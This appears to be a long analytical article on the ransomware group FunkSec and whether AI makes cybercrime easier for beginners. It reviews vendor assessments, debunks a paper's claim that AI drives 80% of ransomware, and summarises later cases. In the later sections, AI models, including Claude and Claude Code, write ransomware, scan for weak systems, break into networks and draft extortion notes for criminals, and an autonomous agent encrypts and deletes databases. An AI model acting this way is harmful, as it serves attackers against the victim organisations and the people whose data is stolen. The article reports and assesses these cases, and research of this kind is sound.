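When Price and Spiteri first assessed FunkSec on 3 December 2024, they thought it had "significant technical capability". They pointed to its working leak site, its 11 announced attacks and the possibility that it had built its own ransomware and DDoS tool. The site's ransomware page was still empty at the time. They also took the high reputation scores of its forum users as a sign of credibility, and expected the threat to grow as more victims appeared on the site. Malpedia repeated the judgment about technical capability in its entry.

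Ian Usher of NCC Group told Raconteur that December 2024, normally a quiet month, had the highest number of ransomware attacks on record. He called the rise of groups like FunkSec "alarming". NCC Group's count included 103 attacks by FunkSec, so FunkSec's own listings may have made the increase look larger than it was.

Bitdefender disagreed that FunkSec's victim count and use of AI made it highly dangerous. It was more concerned about FunkSec's reuse of old victims and its partnerships with other criminals, which might have helped it improve. Check Point Research concluded more broadly that rankings of ransomware groups often depend on the criminals' own claims, and that researchers need more objective ways to measure the threat.

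Check Point Research's *DFIR Report The Gentlemen* (2026) gives an example of such a measure. It examines a ransomware service that had publicly claimed more than 320 victims. One of the service's affiliates had tried to install SystemBC, a program that criminals use to route traffic through infected computers. Data from the server controlling that program showed more than 1,570 victims. A SystemBC infection isn't necessarily a ransomware attack, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. But the server data came from infected computers, not from the criminals' publicity. Nobody has published comparable data for FunkSec.

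## Does FunkSec show that AI makes cybercrime easier to enter?

FunkSec's case suggests that AI makes some parts of cybercrime easier for beginners. The group's members were apparently inexperienced, yet with AI's help they produced their own ransomware and within weeks topped a monthly count of claimed victims. An extortion group has to write or obtain an encryptor, break into computers, get victims to pay, and build a reputation that victims and customers take seriously. AI plausibly helped FunkSec a good deal with the encryptor and somewhat with its reputation, but there is little sign that it helped with break-ins or payments.

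### Where AI helped

AI very likely helped with the encryptor, and it may also have sped up the work. *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), a study by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes seven builds of FunkSec's ransomware from a six-day period in 2025, all based on the same code but with several different project names. The researchers thought this pace suggested help from an LLM, but a programmer could also produce seven builds in a week by making small changes to one program.

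It is harder to tell whether AI helped FunkSec break into computers, because the group's methods are mostly unknown. The closest thing to evidence is funkgenerate, a free tool on the group's site that collected email addresses and possible passwords from web pages and suggested more passwords to try. Kaspersky saw clear signs that an LLM had written parts of it. But nobody has connected the tool to a successful break-in. In November 2024, El_Farado was still asking strangers on a forum how to hack websites, which suggests that AI had not taught El_Farado enough to do it.

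There is no evidence that FunkSec used AI to negotiate with victims either. A chatbot could have helped people with poor English write more convincing demands, but no ransom payment is publicly known.

AI helped FunkSec get noticed. The group introduced itself with the fake Trump call, and "AI-powered ransomware" later made a good headline. But its long list of claimed victims, which it could post without AI, probably did more for its reputation.

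### Compared with what?

Uplift is how much more a person can do with AI than with the other means available to them. In its September 2026 threat report, Anthropic defines it similarly, as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without it. Its investigators look at the speed, scale and depth of attacks. FunkSec's developer may have been unable to write an encryptor alone, but that doesn't show how much uplift he got, because beginners had other ways to get an encryptor.

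Bitdefender notes that some new groups use leaked code from well-known ransomware and others adapt open-source projects. A beginner could also join an existing ransomware service. FSociety, which became FunkSec's partner in January 2025, offered its affiliates a program for building ransomware, tools for controlling infected computers and a playbook of attack methods. Applicants had to pass an interview and already have access to a system or network. An AI-written encryptor wouldn't have helped them get that access.

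Leaked code from an established group might also have worked better than FunkSec's encryptor, which often failed. If so, the group's attacks may have been less harmful because it used AI instead of leaked code.

Writing its own ransomware gave FunkSec some advantages. It didn't have to share its income with a supplier, it could sell the program under its own name, and antivirus software was less likely to recognise new code. Version 1.5 got past most antivirus engines at first. But Palo Alto Networks' malware-analysis service classified all seven builds in the Unit 42 study as malware, and the company's security software raised an alert whenever one ran on a protected computer.

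Unit 42 collected more than 400 malware samples that involved AI in some way, including ordinary malware disguised as AI products. Only 12 reached computers in actual use, and FunkSec's ransomware was the most common family among them, according to SecurityWeek. This is some evidence that the encryptor reached real targets. But the 12 samples came from five families, so at most eight were FunkSec's. One company's data can't show how many other computers the ransomware reached, but there is no sign in it of a large wave of AI-written malware.

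### The security companies' verdicts

Check Point Research took FunkSec as a sign that AI can help even inexperienced people produce and refine advanced tools quickly. Its report concluded that low-skill actors can now use accessible tools to "cast a very large shadow". That describes FunkSec fairly if the shadow means the attention the group attracted rather than the harm it did.

Marc Rivero, a lead security researcher at Kaspersky, went further, saying that AI lets less experienced attackers "quickly develop sophisticated malware at scale". FunkSec's malware is much stronger evidence of speed than of sophistication. Kaspersky saw the group's many low ransom demands as another sign that it used AI to expand. But a group that was reselling old data, or struggling to get paid, would also have had reason to ask for little.

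Bitdefender was much less impressed, writing that FunkSec's use of AI "on its own does not make them remarkable". It thought the group relied on AI because its members didn't know enough about programming, and argued that such a group would have trouble improving its code. FunkSec did keep releasing new versions, and the group said version 2.0 was better at avoiding detection. But nobody has shown that the later versions were much better, so Bitdefender may have been right about this too.

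Bitdefender also accepts that AI-generated code makes it easier to start a ransomware business, but it disputes that this made FunkSec especially dangerous.

All three companies sell security products and promote them alongside their findings on FunkSec. Frightening stories about AI help advertise these products, so all three had an incentive to exaggerate. This makes Bitdefender's scepticism a little more persuasive.

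### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware

FunkSec also became part of a much larger claim about AI and crime. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker et al., 2025) reported that groups using AI were responsible for 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks in 2024. Two of its four authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company. The working paper's summary went further and stated that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks".

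The calculation doesn't support either statement. It counts every attack by eight groups that the researchers believed used AI, whether or not AI played any part in that attack. Those groups made 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks in the data. FunkSec made 74, or 2.6% of the total, while LockBit made 815.

The total is wrong as well. A later table in the paper gives yearly figures for ten groups, and their 2024 attacks add up to exactly 2,811, so the supposed total for all recorded ransomware covers only those ten groups. The 539 attacks not attributed to AI users all came from two of them, Play and Medusa. But the table's heading describes all ten groups as AI-associated, which would make the share 100%.

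The table also lists 34 attacks by FunkSec in 2023, before the group existed. For Akira, which contributed 314 attacks, the paper cites an article whose title described the group as "poised" to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025. That prediction, even if correct, is not evidence of what Akira did in 2024. FunkSec was the smallest of the eight groups listed and one of the few with decent evidence of AI use.

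Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the findings "almost complete nonsense", as TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025) reports. He pointed out that the paper even described Emotet, a malware operation he said had been gone for years, as AI-driven. Marcus Hutchins, known for stopping the WannaCry ransomware in 2017, said he burst out laughing at the title and laughed even harder at the methodology. The paper listed WannaCry as an AI-powered attack, although it spread more than five years before ChatGPT came out.

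Hutchins, quoted in Expel's *AI malware*, goes too far in saying that "not a single claim" in the paper was factual, because its claim that FunkSec used AI was correct.

MIT Sloan took the paper off its website in autumn 2025 and posted a note that it was being updated. Siegel said the main points were that criminals were using AI more, that someone should find a way to measure this, and that companies could prepare. Those points are reasonable, but none of them depends on the 80% figure. Techzine reported that the school had also given its blog post about the research a more neutral title, and that critics saw a possible conflict of interest because two MIT professors sat on Safe Security's board. Infosecurity Magazine's *Why ‘AI-Powered’ Cyber-Attacks Are Not a Serious Threat …Yet* describes the withdrawal as temporary.

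### Is technology the main obstacle?

In *Beyond the Hype*, a 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl argue that people who expect AI to transform ransomware misunderstand how the business grew. In their view, new business models mattered more than new technology. When ransomware took off in the late 2010s, the attacks relied on many techniques criminals had been using in banking malware for nearly a decade. But criminals had begun to target organisations instead of individuals, divide the work among specialists, take payment in cryptocurrency, and build brands that victims would trust enough to negotiate with.

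FunkSec had an encryptor, a leak site, an affiliate scheme and an auction house, but no known ransom payments. AI could help the group produce the parts of a ransomware business without making victims trust it or want to pay.

Lyne and MacColl also argue that access to victims was never the constraint on ransomware, because so many organisations are poorly defended. The Cl0p group used a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data relating to more than a thousand victims at once. It seemed to have trouble dealing with them all, so a tool that found more victims wouldn't have helped it much.

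This part of the argument is less convincing when applied to beginners. Someone like El_Farado can struggle to get access even if Cl0p has plenty. FSociety made access a condition of joining, and FunkSec filled part of its victim list with data that other people had stolen. If AI makes breaking in easier, it could help newcomers a great deal while changing little for established groups.

RUSI expects AI to be most useful in the near future for exploiting stolen data. Ransomware groups often copy whole databases and then lack the time or English skills to find anything valuable in them. Lyne and MacColl cite FulcrumSec, a group that used an LLM to search a victim's data for material to use in negotiations. They also point to Leak Bazaar, a criminal marketplace that opened in March 2026 to sell data from ransomware attacks.

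FunkSec had tried something similar with FunkBID a year earlier, and it had plenty of old data. A group with such data could use an LLM to find the most damaging files and threaten their owners again. It wouldn't have to break in or encrypt anything, so this may be an easier way into extortion than writing ransomware with AI.

### Newer cases

Anthropic's August 2025 threat report describes a seller of AI-written ransomware who resembled FunkSec in some ways but is better documented. The seller was based in the UK, had been active on criminal forums since at least January 2025, and used Anthropic's AI model Claude to develop the product. The basic ransomware cost $400, a kit with a control panel cost $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software cost $1,200. Anthropic's investigators concluded that the seller apparently couldn't program the encryption or fix problems without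 Claude, yet they judged the malware capable. This is stronger evidence that AI helps people write ransomware they couldn't write alone than anything published about FunkSec. But the report describes only offers for sale and names no buyers or victims, so it doesn't show that the seller made money or that anyone used the product successfully.

The same report describes a case in which AI helped with the break-ins and the extortion. One criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an operation that may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month. Claude scanned for weak systems, helped the criminal get into networks, analysed stolen financial records to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and the criminal didn't encrypt any files. This operation was much more serious than anything FunkSec is known to have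 done. But the criminal may not have been a beginner, because they had given Claude a detailed file of preferred methods. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone paid.

In July 2026 the security company Sysdig published what it considered the first documented case of ransomware run by an AI agent. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent entered one server through a known flaw, searched it for passwords, and then attacked a separate database server. When one login failed, it sent a correct fix 31 seconds later. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. But it never saved the encryption key, so paying couldn't have restored the records. The bitcoin address in the note was also a standard example from technical documentation, and Clark couldn't tell whether the attacker controlled it.

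The case also doesn't clearly show that a beginner could run such an attack. Clark writes that the skill needed to run ransomware has fallen to whatever it costs to run an agent. None of the techniques was new, and the targets were badly neglected, so the attack may not have required an expert. But Sysdig couldn't see the operator's instructions to the agent and didn't know where the database server's password came from. Lyne and MacColl maintain that a person still chose the target, built the infrastructure and oversaw each stage. An experienced criminal might have done the difficult parts before the agent started.

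Anthropic's September 2026 report makes the strongest case that AI has made cybercrime easier to enter. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks. The month-long campaign relied on stolen credentials for AI services. The hacktivist got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw, and in a separate attack took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Anthropic concludes that campaigns like this would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. No one has confirmed that FunkSec, which also claimed a political cause, did anything comparable. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, describes them as untypical, and doesn't establish how much the hacktivist could have done without AI.

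Evidence from criminal markets suggests that AI agents for carrying out attacks are not yet easy to buy. ZeroFox, a threat-intelligence company, found a boom in criminal chatbots and stolen access to AI services on forums and Telegram in the first half of 2026, but no packaged attack agents. It considered the agents' output unreliable and likely to produce extortion demands that didn't work. Its researchers still expected the next ransomware campaign run by an AI agent to come from an unknown or little-respected group like FunkSec. Assured (2026) reports a warning from an agency working on AI defences for critical systems that attackers will soon be able to carry out fully autonomous attacks. This forecast concerns what AI will be able to do more than who will be able to use it.

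Overall attack numbers don't show whether AI makes cybercrime easier to enter either. Ransomware reached record levels in the third quarter of 2026, according to Check Point Research, but the increase could come from experienced groups working faster. Unit 42 found in its incident-response work that AI and other efficiencies had cut the time an attack takes from days to hours, which would help professionals too. Check Point also found that the market became more concentrated in the first quarter of 2026, with the ten largest groups accounting for 71% of the total. If AI were helping large numbers of beginners run successful ransomware groups, the smaller groups' share would probably have grown.

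FunkSec's failures are a poor guide to what beginners can do now, because the group was using the tools of late 2024. The JADEPUFFER agent, by contrast, ran its own code, read the errors and corrected them. Such an agent could probably have found and fixed the wallpaper fault in FunkSec's encryptor before any victim saw it, but it might not have helped the group get paid.
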